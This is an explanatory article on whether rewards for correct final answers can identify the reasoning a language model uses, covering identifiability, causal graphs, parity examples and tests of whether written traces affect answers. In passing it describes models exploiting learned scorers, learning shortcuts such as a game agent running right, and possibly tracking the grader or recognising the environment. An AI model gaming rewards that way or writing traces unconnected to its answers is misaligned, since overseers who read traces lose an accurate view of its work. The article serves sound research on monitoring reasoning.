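# Whether rewards on final answers can identify the reasoning process a model uses

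## What it would mean for a reward to identify a reasoning process

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small unit (a token) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text, mostly from the web, and then train it further to make it useful. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make high-reward attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward often depends only on whether the final answer is right. The model still writes out its reasoning before it answers, and people read that reasoning to check the work or to guess what the model will do on new questions. These readers assume that rewarding right answers has determined, or at least revealed, a particular way of reaching them. In statistics, this assumption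 is a claim about identifiability.

The method is now used at a very large scale. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that reinforcement learning and other late-stage training rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Much of that training scores only final answers, or nearly so.

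### Training on answers that a program can check

For many tasks, it is hard to write down the right reasoning but easy to check the final answer. A grader can compare a number with the known result or run a code patch against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training with rewards on final answers, uses this difference as its starting point. The model finds its own reasoning, and training reinforces the reasoning that leads to good answers.

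The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI published one of the best-known versions in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One round of training for its model R1-Zero goes roughly like this:

1. The training program picks a question, say "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?"
2. The model writes a reasoning trace, which is the text between the question and the final answer.
3. The model gives its final answer in a fixed format, so that a program can find it.
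4. A rule compares the answer with the stored one (5050) and awards, say, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
5. After 16 attempts at the same question, the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then changes the network's weights so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts reach 5050. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The algorithm applies that single score to the entire output, including the trace. An attempt that derived 5050 properly and one that made errors in the derivation but still wrote 5050 both get +1.73. If all 16 attempts are right, every reward equals the average, so the scores are all zero and don't change the model,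 however the attempts reached the answer.

Rewarding correct answers worked very well at producing them. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Besides the reward for correct answers, R1-Zero earned reward for putting its reasoning between designated tags, and the later model R1 earned reward for the share of its trace in the target language. Both bonuses depend on the trace, but not on whether the reasoning is any good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the matching rule can also deny reward to a model that solved a problem correctly but formatted the answer differently.

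Strictly, an outcome reward is a score that depends only on the question and the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) defines an outcome reward as one number for the whole attempt, and a process reward as a number for each next step, given the question and the steps so far. Checking an answer is reliable but doesn't directly show which steps helped. Step scores provide that information, but they usually come from another neural network, which can make mistakes that the model in training can learn to exploit. DeepSeek-AI kept learned scorers out of R1-Zero's training for that reason.

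Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, on grade-school word problems. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for models trained on final answers and 22.3% for models that imitated human solutions. The reasoning traces differed more. Among problems with a right final answer, annotators found a mistaken step in 12.4% of traces from a model that began with only five worked examples and then trained on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the model with step-level rewards. These estimates are imprecise. They rest on 200 problems per model, and the 12.4% ranges from 2.1% to 22.8% depending on whether both annotators or just one had to flag the mistake. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers got down to 3.7%, so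 the same kind of reward went with quite different traces depending on where the model started.

On a harder set of problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) did find that step supervision improved the answers themselves. Its best model solved 78% of a test subset, after people had supplied 800,000 labels on individual steps. But a scorer that reads the steps doesn't necessarily respond to their quality. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) compared the scores of outputs grouped by whether the answer was right and whether the steps were valid. Correct answers with invalid steps scored about as high as correct answers with valid steps. An outcome reward produces this result by construction because it checks only the answer, but the paper found that the scores from two learned step scorers also followed the answer much more closely than the steps.

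*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided the data cover the steps that the policies of interest would take. This does not show that rewards on final answers identify a reasoning process. The paper's "outcome" is the sum of hidden scores for the individual steps, which depends on those steps. When only the final answer scores, every earlier step has a hidden score of zero, so zeros are all there is to recover for those steps. The theorem also concerns the total reward a policy earns, which does not determine the separate step scores. Adding a constant to every score at step one and subtracting it from every score at step two would leave all the totals the same.

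### Causal models, interventions and environments

How an answer comes about is a causal question, and a structural causal model is the standard way to write such questions down. It consists of variables and, for each variable with causes inside the model, an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a gas grill as its example:

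- gas level = gas connected (0 or 1) × knob setting (0 to 3)
- flame = gas level × igniter pressed (0 or 1)
- how cooked the meat is = flame × meat on the grill (0 or 1)

If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, then the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights a low flame with a match has replaced the second equation with "flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare, although the knob is still at 3. The intervention changes only the flame and its effects. Seeing a low flame without having intervened would instead be a reason to think that somebody had turned the knob down.

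An environment is a setting with its own distribution of circumstances. At home the gas is always connected and the cook always presses the igniter, so the knob's position predicts whether the meat cooks just as accurately as the flame does. At a campsite the gas is sometimes disconnected, so the knob becomes less reliable while the flame predicts as well as before. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses this kind of contrast to find causes. Its method takes data from several environments and looks for the variables whose relation to the target stays the same in all of them. The investigator doesn't need to know what makes the environments differ, as long as nothing interferes with the target directly. Two kitchens with identical habits would not help, because the knob and the flame would predict equally well in both.

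For a language model, the variables are the question, the trace, the answer and the reward. The trace depends on the question, and the answer may depend on the question, the trace or both. An outcome reward depends only on the question and the answer. An environment is a setting with its own distribution of questions and cues, in which the model answers and a grader scores the answer. Engineers use the word more loosely, for any task with a scorer, and Lambert estimates that current large training runs include about a million environments in that sense. That estimate doesn't measure how many of them differ in ways that would help identify the reasoning process.

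### What identifiability means

A question may be impossible to answer from data either because there are too few observations or because no number of observations of that kind would answer it. Identifiability concerns the second problem, so analyses of it assume unlimited data.

Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, give a definition broad enough to apply to networks. Take a set of hypotheses. Let λ(M) be what one would observe if hypothesis M were true, and let θ(M) be the thing one wants to know about M. Then θ is identifiable if, for any two hypotheses M and M′ in the set,

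λ(M) = λ(M′) implies θ(M) = θ(M′).

In other words, two hypotheses that differ in the respect we care about never produce the same distribution of evidence. Their example shows that this depends on which hypotheses are allowed. Knowing that a number's square is 4 does not identify the number, since it could be 2 or −2, but it does if negative numbers are ruled out.

For a language model, M describes a mechanism, which is the computation inside the model that turns a question into an answer, whether or not the trace shows it. The evidence λ(M) is the distribution of questions, final answers and scores in training. Mechanisms with the same λ form an equivalence class, and we cannot tell them apart from this evidence. Some differences between mechanisms also don't count as differences in reasoning. For example, renumbering the neurons in a layer rearranges the weights but doesn't change how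 the model reasons. We therefore have to state which differences count, and the aim is always to identify a mechanism up to that stated equivalence.

### Three things one might want to identify

In the earlier example of the sum from 1 to 100, a model might have memorised the famous answer, 5050. It might instead add the numbers one by one or use the formula n(n + 1)/2. All three approaches earn full marks.

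The least demanding target is the model's answers to questions that never occur in training. If training asks only for the sum to 100, the reward does not determine what the model will answer for the sum to 137. Basse and Bojinov treat missing data in the same way, since observed responses do not determine the distribution of unobserved ones without an assumption that connects the two. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level, and learned to run right. As long as the coin stays there, running right and seeking the coin earn the same score. Better data can at least partly close this sort of gap, because the shortcut fails once the coin moves or training asks for the sum to 137.

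We might also want to identify what part the written trace plays in producing the answer. A model could write out the formula but recall 5050 from memory. The natural test is to intervene on the trace. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut the trace off at successive tokens, made the model answer early, and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. They found that training on answers does not necessarily make the trace matter to the answer. Collecting more questions and scored answers does little by itself to settle this, because that data doesn't include the trace.

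In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges a solution and earns reward for a correct verdict on its outcome. If the validity of the steps determines the outcome, and the model needs its written thought to reach an accurate verdict, then the thought must contain information about the steps. This seems right, but a sceptic's doubts are mostly about the second condition. An experimenter would have to establish it separately, for instance by checking that the model does worse without the thought.

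The hardest target to identify is the algorithm inside the network. Adding the integers from 1 to n one at a time gives the same result as applying n(n + 1)/2, so rewarding correct answers to such sums cannot distinguish the two methods. Looking inside the network gives more evidence, but possibly still not enough. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied the statistical notion of identifiability to explanations of networks and found that several incompatible algorithms could pass the standard tests on one tiny network.

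Anyone who knew the full algorithm could predict the model's answers on other questions and tell whether it uses its trace, but knowing both of those things would not be enough to work out the algorithm. A user who only wants right answers on new questions doesn't need to know the algorithm, while a safety team that reads traces for signs of trouble needs to know what role the traces play in producing the answers.

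### Two senses of "identify"

"The reward identifies the mechanism" can be a claim about training, meaning that training on this reward can produce only one mechanism. It can also be a claim about evidence, meaning that someone with the reward record (the questions, answers and scores) can infer which mechanism the model has.

Either can hold without the other. Two runs of the same training end at the same network if they start from the same weights, use the same random numbers and run on hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly. Training has then fixed a single mechanism, but an observer who sees only perfect scores cannot tell which one. If instead some runs end in a model that memorises and others in a model that adds, training has not fixed the mechanism, but the observer can tell which of the two a given run produced by asking the model one question about 137.

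The observer may also have more information than the reward provides. Every wrong answer scores 0, but an observer can read the answer itself, and 4950 (the sum from 1 to 99) suggests a different mistake than 5000 does. Training also has influences besides the reward. Lambert describes a stage before reinforcement learning in which developers train the model on full reasoning traces, and thinks it unclear whether any base model with minimal reasoning ability of this kind still exists. If training reliably produces the same reasoning process, the starting model, rather than the reward, may be the reason.

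The main arguments about outcome rewards use these senses as follows.

| Argument | Sense of "identify" | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Many mechanisms earn the same reward | Both | All three |
| d-separation (reading independences off a causal graph) for question, trace and answer | Observer infers | Part played by the trace |
| Training favours some mechanisms among equally rewarded ones | Training selects | Answers outside the training support; algorithm |
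| Varied environments single out the causes of the right answer | Observer infers; training selects only under extra assumptions | Answers outside the training support |
| Success across many environments proves something about the agent | Observer infers | Algorithm, in part |
| A model may track the grader or recognise the environment | Both | Answers outside the training support; algorithm |
| Examining the model's internals | Observer infers, from more than the reward record | Algorithm |
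| Changing the training so that answers reveal the reasoning | Training selects, and the observer can then infer | Part played by the trace; algorithm |

The argument from varied environments is the easiest to misapply. Peters and colleagues assume an analyst who tests candidate sets of variables against the data and rejects those whose relation to the target shifts. A reinforcement learning update raises the probability of whatever scored above average, without running any such test. A theorem about what the analyst may conclude therefore applies to training only if something else ensures that training ends at a predictor the analyst would have kept.

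## Why the same reward is compatible with many mechanisms

Several mechanisms can earn full marks for the sum from 1 to 100. The same thing happens with any outcome reward, and the argument for this takes three premises:

1. An outcome reward depends only on the question and the final answer.
2. The training objective is the average of that reward, over the training questions and the model's attempts at them.
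3. A question that never occurs in training contributes nothing to the average.

When rewards depend only on final answers, the only property of a model that affects its average reward is how often it gives each answer to each training question. Two mechanisms that produce the same frequencies earn the same average reward, no matter how else they differ.

To see where the trace drops out, write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the final answer. Let D(x) be the probability that training asks question x, and r(x, y) the reward. For a mechanism M, the average reward is

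J(M) = Σₓ D(x) Σ_z Σ_y p_M(z | x) · p_M(y | x, z) · r(x, y).

Since r(x, y) doesn't contain z, we can add up over the traces first. That sum is just the overall probability that the model answers y, by way of any trace, so

J(M) = Σₓ D(x) Σ_y p_M(y | x) · r(x, y).

Questions with D(x) = 0 also drop out, leaving only the training support, the set of questions with nonzero probability in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* writes a process reward as a sum of terms r_t(x, z₁:ₜ), each of which contains the trace up to step t, so a process reward doesn't simplify in this way.

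Suppose model A writes a sound derivation in 80% of its attempts at the sum and then answers 5050 nine times out of ten. In the other 20%, it writes a muddled derivation and answers 5050 four times out of ten. Its average reward is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Model B writes the same irrelevant sentence every time and answers 5050 in 80% of attempts, so it also earns 0.80. Someone with the full reward record still can't use it to tell the models apart if they also give the same wrong answers equally often, because the record then has the same distribution for both.

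Real training rarely satisfies the first premise exactly. R1-Zero's bonus for reasoning tags, for example, separates models that write the tags from models that don't, but leaves everything else about the trace open. Many developers also penalise the model for drifting away from its starting point, and that penalty does depend on the trace. Jia and colleagues give the best policy under such a penalty. It assigns each output a probability proportional to

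(probability under the starting model) × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reward depends only on the question and answer, the second factor is the same for all traces that end in the same answer. A starting model that reaches 5050 by derivation three times as often as by recall will therefore still do so at the optimum. The penalty settles how often each trace occurs, but it does so by preserving the starting model's habits.

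### Parity on three bits

We can count the possibilities in a smaller example. Each question is a string of three bits, and the right answer is its parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose training uses only strings whose first two bits are equal.

| Input | In training? | Parity | Last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | yes | 0 | 0 |
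| 111 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | no | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a model is rewarded for outputting the parity of three bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. In every training input, the first two bits are equal. Together they contain either no ones or two, so they never affect the parity. A model that copies the last bit therefore scores 100% in training, the same as a model that computes the parity of all three bits. On the four inputs where the first two bits differ, copying the last bit always gives the wrong answer, so the copying model's score falls to 50% if all eight inputs occur equally often.

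There are 2⁸ = 256 functions from three bits to one bit. Training fixes the output for four of the eight inputs, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit perfectly. Each new input halves that number. Testing the input 100 would be enough to reveal the copying, but ruling out every function except parity requires all four missing inputs.

The reward separates the two functions even if the missing inputs are rare. If they make up 1% of training, copying scores 99% and parity scores 100%. But training may still not remove the copying. A model that copies the last bit in all 16 attempts at the input 100 gets a reward of zero each time, so the group-averaged update described earlier makes no change.

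Now suppose training covers all eight inputs and the model is always right. It might still compute the answer in several ways:

- from the left, by finding the parity of the first two bits and combining it with the third
- from the right, by finding the parity of the last two bits and combining it with the first
- by counting the ones and checking whether the count is odd

On 110, working from the left gives an intermediate result of 0, working from the right gives 1, and counting gives 2. All three methods then answer 0. They also agree on the only other seven possible inputs, so the formula gives them equal reward for every choice of D.

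Even a reward that checks the steps may not determine whether a model writes them out. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on a mixture of parity examples, some with running results from the left and some with only the answer. One of its rewards gives full marks both to a correct list of running results and to a correct answer alone.

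### Gaps that more questions can close and gaps that they cannot

The gap between two mechanisms is closable if they would answer some question differently. Training or testing on that question can then separate them, provided that somebody scores or reads the answers. The gap is unclosable if, for every question, both mechanisms give each possible answer with the same probability. Questions and scored answers can't separate such mechanisms, but other evidence might. For example, anyone who could observe the intermediate result on 110 would know which of the three parity methods the model was using.

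Even when more questions could identify the function a model computes, the number needed can be impractical. With 40 bits there are about 1.1 trillion inputs, and leaving out just one leaves two functions that fit. Assumptions can greatly reduce the number of questions. If we assume that the model computes the parity of some fixed subset of the bits, the three-bit problem has only eight candidates. Training on strings whose first two bits are equal leaves two of them, the parity of the last bit alone and the parity of all three, and one more question decides between them. For 40 bits, 40 questions are enough, each with a single 1 in a different place. However, right answers can't confirm the assumption unless they cover every input, although wrong answers can refute it.

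*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that predictors that did equally well on held-out data from the training domain behaved very differently in deployment. It documented these gaps, which can be closed, in many applications, including medical imaging and clinical risk prediction. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) made a similar point about goals. If the training environment doesn't contain enough information to distinguish several goals, a model may do well in training while pursuing the wrong one. The paper adds that training selects a model only by its output, which creates further ambiguity.

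Some mechanisms seem impossible to tell apart from final answers in theory but can be told apart in practice, because real networks carry out algorithms imperfectly. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to work out the order of three or five objects after up to 100 shuffles. The models learned one of two mechanisms, sometimes depending only on the order of the training data. One mechanism combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then finds the rest by a similar merging process.

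Both kinds of model were almost perfectly accurate up to about the training length, then became much less accurate on longer sequences. The pure merging models generally stayed accurate at greater lengths. The other models still got the odd-or-even part right at lengths where they got the exact order wrong, so their wrong answers contain information that a score of 0 leaves out. All these models were trained on the correct order after every reshuffling, not on an outcome reward, so the experiment is evidence about what can be learned from answers, not about what reinforcement learning selects.

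In the 1970s, the psychologist John Anderson argued that behavioural data could not distinguish rival theories of how people represent things in memory, for example as images or as propositions. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem did not support this conclusion. Hayes-Roth listed five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of one theory with the corresponding states of the other.

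The parity example doesn't need that assumption. Counts of 0 and 2 both give a running parity of 0, so the function from count to parity is not invertible, yet the two mechanisms always produce the same answer. The criticism is still a good reason to specify the two mechanisms and the kind of evidence before concluding that a gap can't be closed. Psychologists, for example, can also measure response times, which an outcome reward leaves out.

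### Tasks that need intermediate steps

A defender of outcome rewards might reply that hard questions force a model to reason in writing. This is partly right because a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. It can therefore do many calculations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Once it has written a token, the next pass can build on it.

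Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, if they must answer immediately, transformers with constant depth and precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are problems that circuits of constant depth and modest size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. With T written steps, such transformers can solve anything that a circuit with T gates can. In the paper's experiments on tasks such as composing permutations and repeated squaring, models without intermediate steps needed great depth or failed, while fairly shallow models with steps succeeded.

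If a shallow model reliably combines long sequences of reshufflings, then it isn't answering in one go, assuming some widely believed conjectures about circuits. The answers alone therefore rule out one kind of mechanism, but many remain. The model could combine the reshufflings from the left, from the right or in groups, and each method gives a different useful trace. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that on a multi-step graph task, a model can earn almost full reward either by walking straight to the goal or by wandering back and forth.

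Even the steps a model needs to reach its answer don't have to mean what they appear to mean. Five objects can be arranged in 120 orders, for example, and a model could consistently write each order under the name of another, decode the names as it went along, and still get the right answer.

How hard a question must be before a model has to write out steps depends on how much serial computation the model can do between two tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this as the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, counting an operation such as one addition as one step. Its upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The true depths may be much lower,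 but a short parity problem certainly doesn't require these models to write out steps.

Opaque serial depth depends on the function being computed, not on how it is implemented, so two methods that compute the same function have the same depth. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a version that developers can calculate before training from the architecture, training recipe and deployment set-up. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change this value, so the value can't show which mechanism the training produced.

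Many training tasks seem too easy to require written steps, at least in the experiments of Yu and colleagues. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks, and on 18 of them the trace had little or no effect on the answer by the end of training. Where the traces neither affected the answer nor contained enough information for another model to find the answer, training the model to answer directly worked about as well or better. But traces reliably became more important on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points, which fits the idea that some tasks do make the model use its steps.

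Another version of the objection is that a mathematics problem has so many possible wrong answers that bad reasoning should rarely reach the right one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) supports this. On 500 mathematics problems, a language model acting as judge very rarely found valid reasoning with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning with a right one. This is good evidence that right answers usually came with valid written steps in the models tested, but it doesn't show that the steps produced the answers.

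The pattern also doesn't hold for every way of training. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained some transformers on correct traces from a formal solver and others on corrupted traces unrelated to the problem. The second group performed about as well as the first, and better on problems unlike those in training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a result in the other direction, in which correct traces led to correct solutions on only 28% of test problems. Both results concern particular tasks, but they suggest that a correct answer doesn't generally guarantee a sound trace.

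### Learning from outcomes as efficiently as from steps

The theorem by Jia and colleagues (ICML 2025) suggests a different objection. If final scores are nearly as useful as step scores, and step scores can distinguish good reasoning from bad, then perhaps final scores can too.

The theorem starts from a record of N attempts, each with all of its steps and one total score. The learner has a set 𝓡 of candidate rules for scoring steps and picks the rule r̂ whose totals best fit the recorded ones, by least squares. Let J(π) be the true average total reward of a policy π (a way of choosing each next step), and J_r̂(π) the average that the fitted rule predicts. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

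|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C(π) · log(|𝓡| / δ) / N ).

Here H is the number of steps per attempt, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The coverage term C(π) is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often π takes that action in that state and how often the policy that produced the record did. If attempts become four times as long and coverage stays the same, the learner needs 4³ = 64 times as many of them for the same guarantee. The number of attempts needed grows quickly with their length, but polynomially rather than exponentially.

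The conditions are:

- The attempts come independently from one fixed policy, before the learning begins.
- The learner observes every step, though not the score for each step.
- The total is the sum of the step scores, and each step score depends only on the current state and action.
- The true scoring rule is among the candidates.
- C(π) is bounded for every policy that the learner might choose.

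This result is surprising because errors in the step scores could cancel out in the recorded totals but not in the totals for a new policy. The proof relies on different attempts passing through the same states. If many beginnings lead to a state and many endings follow it, the totals can be accurate for every combination only if the beginnings all have nearly the same error and the endings all have nearly the opposite error. The total is therefore also accurate when a new policy recombines these beginnings and endings.

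Language models that write one token at a time fit this picture badly because their state is normally the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues point out that the data then essentially have to cover whole attempts. If the recorded policy chose the right token with probability ½ at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always chooses it, the coverage term is 2²⁰, or about a million. It would be only 2 if the state did not depend on earlier choices.

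The theorem also doesn't cover learners that collect their own data as they improve, as reasoning models do in training. For that case, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that is efficient if a single data distribution could cover everything the candidate policies might do. But they also constructed a two-step problem with d-dimensional rewards where the number of attempts needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with d. If each step is scored, about d²/ε² attempts are enough to get within ε of the best reward.

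If all the conditions hold and the data are unlimited, the theorem gives the learner the exact value of J(π) for every policy it covers. In the parity example, working from the left, working from the right and counting all have J = 1. The learner can find a policy with full reward, but even with unlimited data the theorem doesn't determine which of the three methods that policy will use.

Step scores derived from final answers can't distinguish these mechanisms either. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner can safely use the advantage as its step score. A step's advantage is the expected reward after taking it minus the average expected reward from the same point, if a reference policy μ finishes the attempt. Over a policy π's attempts, the advantages add up on average to J(π) − J(μ), the difference between the two policies' expected rewards. J(μ) doesn't depend on π, so these step scores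 rank policies exactly as the final answers do. An invalid step that made the answer 5050 more likely would earn a positive score.

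## What d-separation shows about question, written reasoning and answer

The reward record leaves out the reasoning trace. An observer who also saves the traces can distinguish some mechanisms that earn the same reward by looking at how traces and answers vary together over many attempts. The rule for working out how these mechanisms differ is d-separation, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. It starts from a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and gives the independences that any data from that graph must show.

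### Chains, forks and colliders

The gas grill has examples of all the patterns that matter:

- **Chain:** knob → flame → meat. A high knob setting is evidence that the meat is cooked. Someone who already knows the size of the flame learns nothing more about the meat from the knob.
- **Fork:** lid temperature ← flame → meat. A hot lid is also evidence of cooked meat, but again not to someone who knows the size of the flame.
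- **Collider:** knob → flame ← igniter. Suppose the cook sets the knob and presses the igniter without regard to each other. The two are then independent. But if there is no flame and the knob is at 3, it becomes likely that nobody pressed the igniter. Learning about a common effect makes its causes dependent.

Conditioning on a set of variables blocks a path if the set contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path. A collider blocks the path by itself, unless the set contains the collider or one of its effects. If every path between two variables is blocked, the set d-separates them, and they must be independent given that set.

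An outcome reward is a collider, since the question and the answer both affect it. If a model answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin, its answers are independent of the right answers over all attempts, but always match them among the rewarded attempts. An analyst who keeps only the rewarded attempts would therefore see a perfect relation between question and answer, even though the question had no effect on the answer.

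### Four graphs for the same three variables

As before, x is the question, z is the trace and y is the answer. We compare four graphs. In the last one, h is a hidden computation, such as one that determines the answer before the model writes anything.

| Graph | Arrows | Independence among x, z and y | Can changing the trace change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | x → z → y | x and y, given z | Yes |
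| Fork | z ← x → y | z and y, given x | No |
| Two routes | x → z → y and x → y | None | Yes |
| Hidden cause | x → h, h → z, h → y | None | No |

People who read traces to check a model's work hope that the chain is the correct graph, so that the trace affects the answer. In the fork and the hidden-cause graph, the trace has no effect on the answer, and the model could have given the same answer without it.

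Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests can't distinguish them however much data there is. For example, the chain x → z → y is equivalent to its reverse, y → z → x, but we can rule out the reverse here because the model writes its answer last. The chain and the fork are not equivalent, so independence tests on saved traces can in principle distinguish them.

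The two-route graph and the hidden-cause graph imply no independences among the three observed variables, so these tests can't distinguish them. The hidden-cause graph is compatible with any data, because the hidden computation could determine each trace and answer together, at the observed frequencies, before the model writes either. Ruling out this possibility requires either an intervention or an assumption about how the model works.

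### A question of one bit

Suppose the question is a single bit, 0 or 1 equally often, and the right answer is the same bit. The trace is a copy of the question that is right 90% of the time. Here are four ways to produce the answer:

- **Chain:** the answer copies the trace exactly.
- **Fork:** the answer copies the question with 90% accuracy, and its errors are independent of the trace's errors.
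- **Two routes:** a coin flip decides which of those two things the model does.
- **Hidden cause:** the question comes in many wordings, and the model misreads 10% of them. It writes the bit it thinks it read in both the trace and the answer.

| Mechanism | Average reward | Trace and answer agree | Accuracy after forcing a wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.9 | 100% | 0 |
| Fork | 0.9 | 82% | 0.9 |
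| Two routes | 0.9 | 91% | 0.45 |
| Hidden cause | 0.9 | 100% | 0.9 |

The 82% comes from 0.9 × 0.9 (both copies right) plus 0.1 × 0.1 (both wrong). The rewards are the same for the chain, the fork and the hidden cause. The saved traces distinguish the chain from the fork, because a wrong trace in the chain always comes with a wrong answer, while the answer in the fork is right 90% of the time whether or not the trace is right. But they don't distinguish the chain from the hidden cause if the observer records only the bits. Forcing a wrong trace distinguishes these two, because accuracy falls to 0 in the chain and stays at 0.9 with the hidden cause.

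If every copy is exact, each of these mechanisms produces 0, 0, 0 half of the time and 1, 1, 1 the other half. In this example, only forcing a wrong trace still separates the chain from the fork, with an accuracy of 0 for the chain and 1 for the fork.

This happens because the data no longer satisfy faithfulness, the assumption that they show no independences beyond those the graph implies. (This sense of faithfulness is unrelated to whether a trace is honest.) The chain implies that x and y are independent given z. With exact copies, z and y are also independent given x, since z never varies once x is known, and x and z are independent given y. Under faithfulness, each of these independences rules out an arrow between the two variables it involves. Together they would rule out every arrow, even though the three variables always match.

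As training makes a model more reliable, its transcripts contain less evidence about how it works, even before the copies become perfect. If the copies are 90% accurate, an observer needs 16 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the fork's trace and answer disagree at least once. At 99.9% accuracy, the observer needs about 1,500.

### When transcripts are enough

Ordinary language models compute the probability of each next token from the text so far, and the only randomness is in sampling each token. The probability of an answer given a question and a trace is therefore the same whether the model wrote the trace or an experimenter pasted it in. If repeated attempts at exactly the same question produce different traces, and the answers vary with the traces, then the trace affects the answer.

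Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, argue that transcripts alone can't show whether a model needs its trace, and that finding out always requires an intervention. This seems too strong when the trace varies between attempts at the same question, but it is right when the trace doesn't vary. For example, the model that misreads some wordings writes the same bit every time it sees a given wording, so repeating the question doesn't show whether the model needs its trace.

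All of this also requires a complete log. Agents, models that act over many steps with tools and websites, often respond to things missing from the log. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which steps earned a reward, gives a small example in which even the direction of an effect cannot be identified.

Say an agent chooses between servers 0 and 1 after seeing a status light that the log doesn't record. The light shows 0 or 1 equally often, the agent always picks the matching server, and it always succeeds. The recorded text is the same every time, both actions occur half of the time, and the reward is always 1. The log doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had picked the other server, and here are two possibilities:

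| Light | Server picked | Reward | Reward for the other server, case A | Reward for the other server, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In case A, server 1 always works and server 0 works only when the light shows 0. Picking server 1 instead of server 0 therefore raises the average reward by ½. In case B, server 0 always works and server 1 works only when the light shows 1, so the same choice lowers the average reward by ½. The text, the actions and the rewards are identical in the two cases, so no method that uses only those can determine whether picking server 1 helped or hurt.

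An experimenter who can restore the situation and try both servers gets an unbiased estimate of the effect. Zhang warns that feeding the same text back to the model doesn't always restore the situation, because this leaves out the state of any outside system and may not exactly reproduce the model's own state.

### Measuring the two independences

Yu and colleagues' April 2026 report on outcome rewards, which later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML, turns the two independences in the table into measurements.

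The first is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), which tests whether the answer is independent of the trace given the question, as in the fork. It summarises their truncation test in one number. If p_k is the probability that the model gives to its original answer after only the first k of a trace's T tokens, then

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T).

Here p_T is the probability after the whole trace, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are and is zero only when they are equal. If the model's answer is fixed before it starts to write, every p_k is close to p_T and CIR is close to 0.

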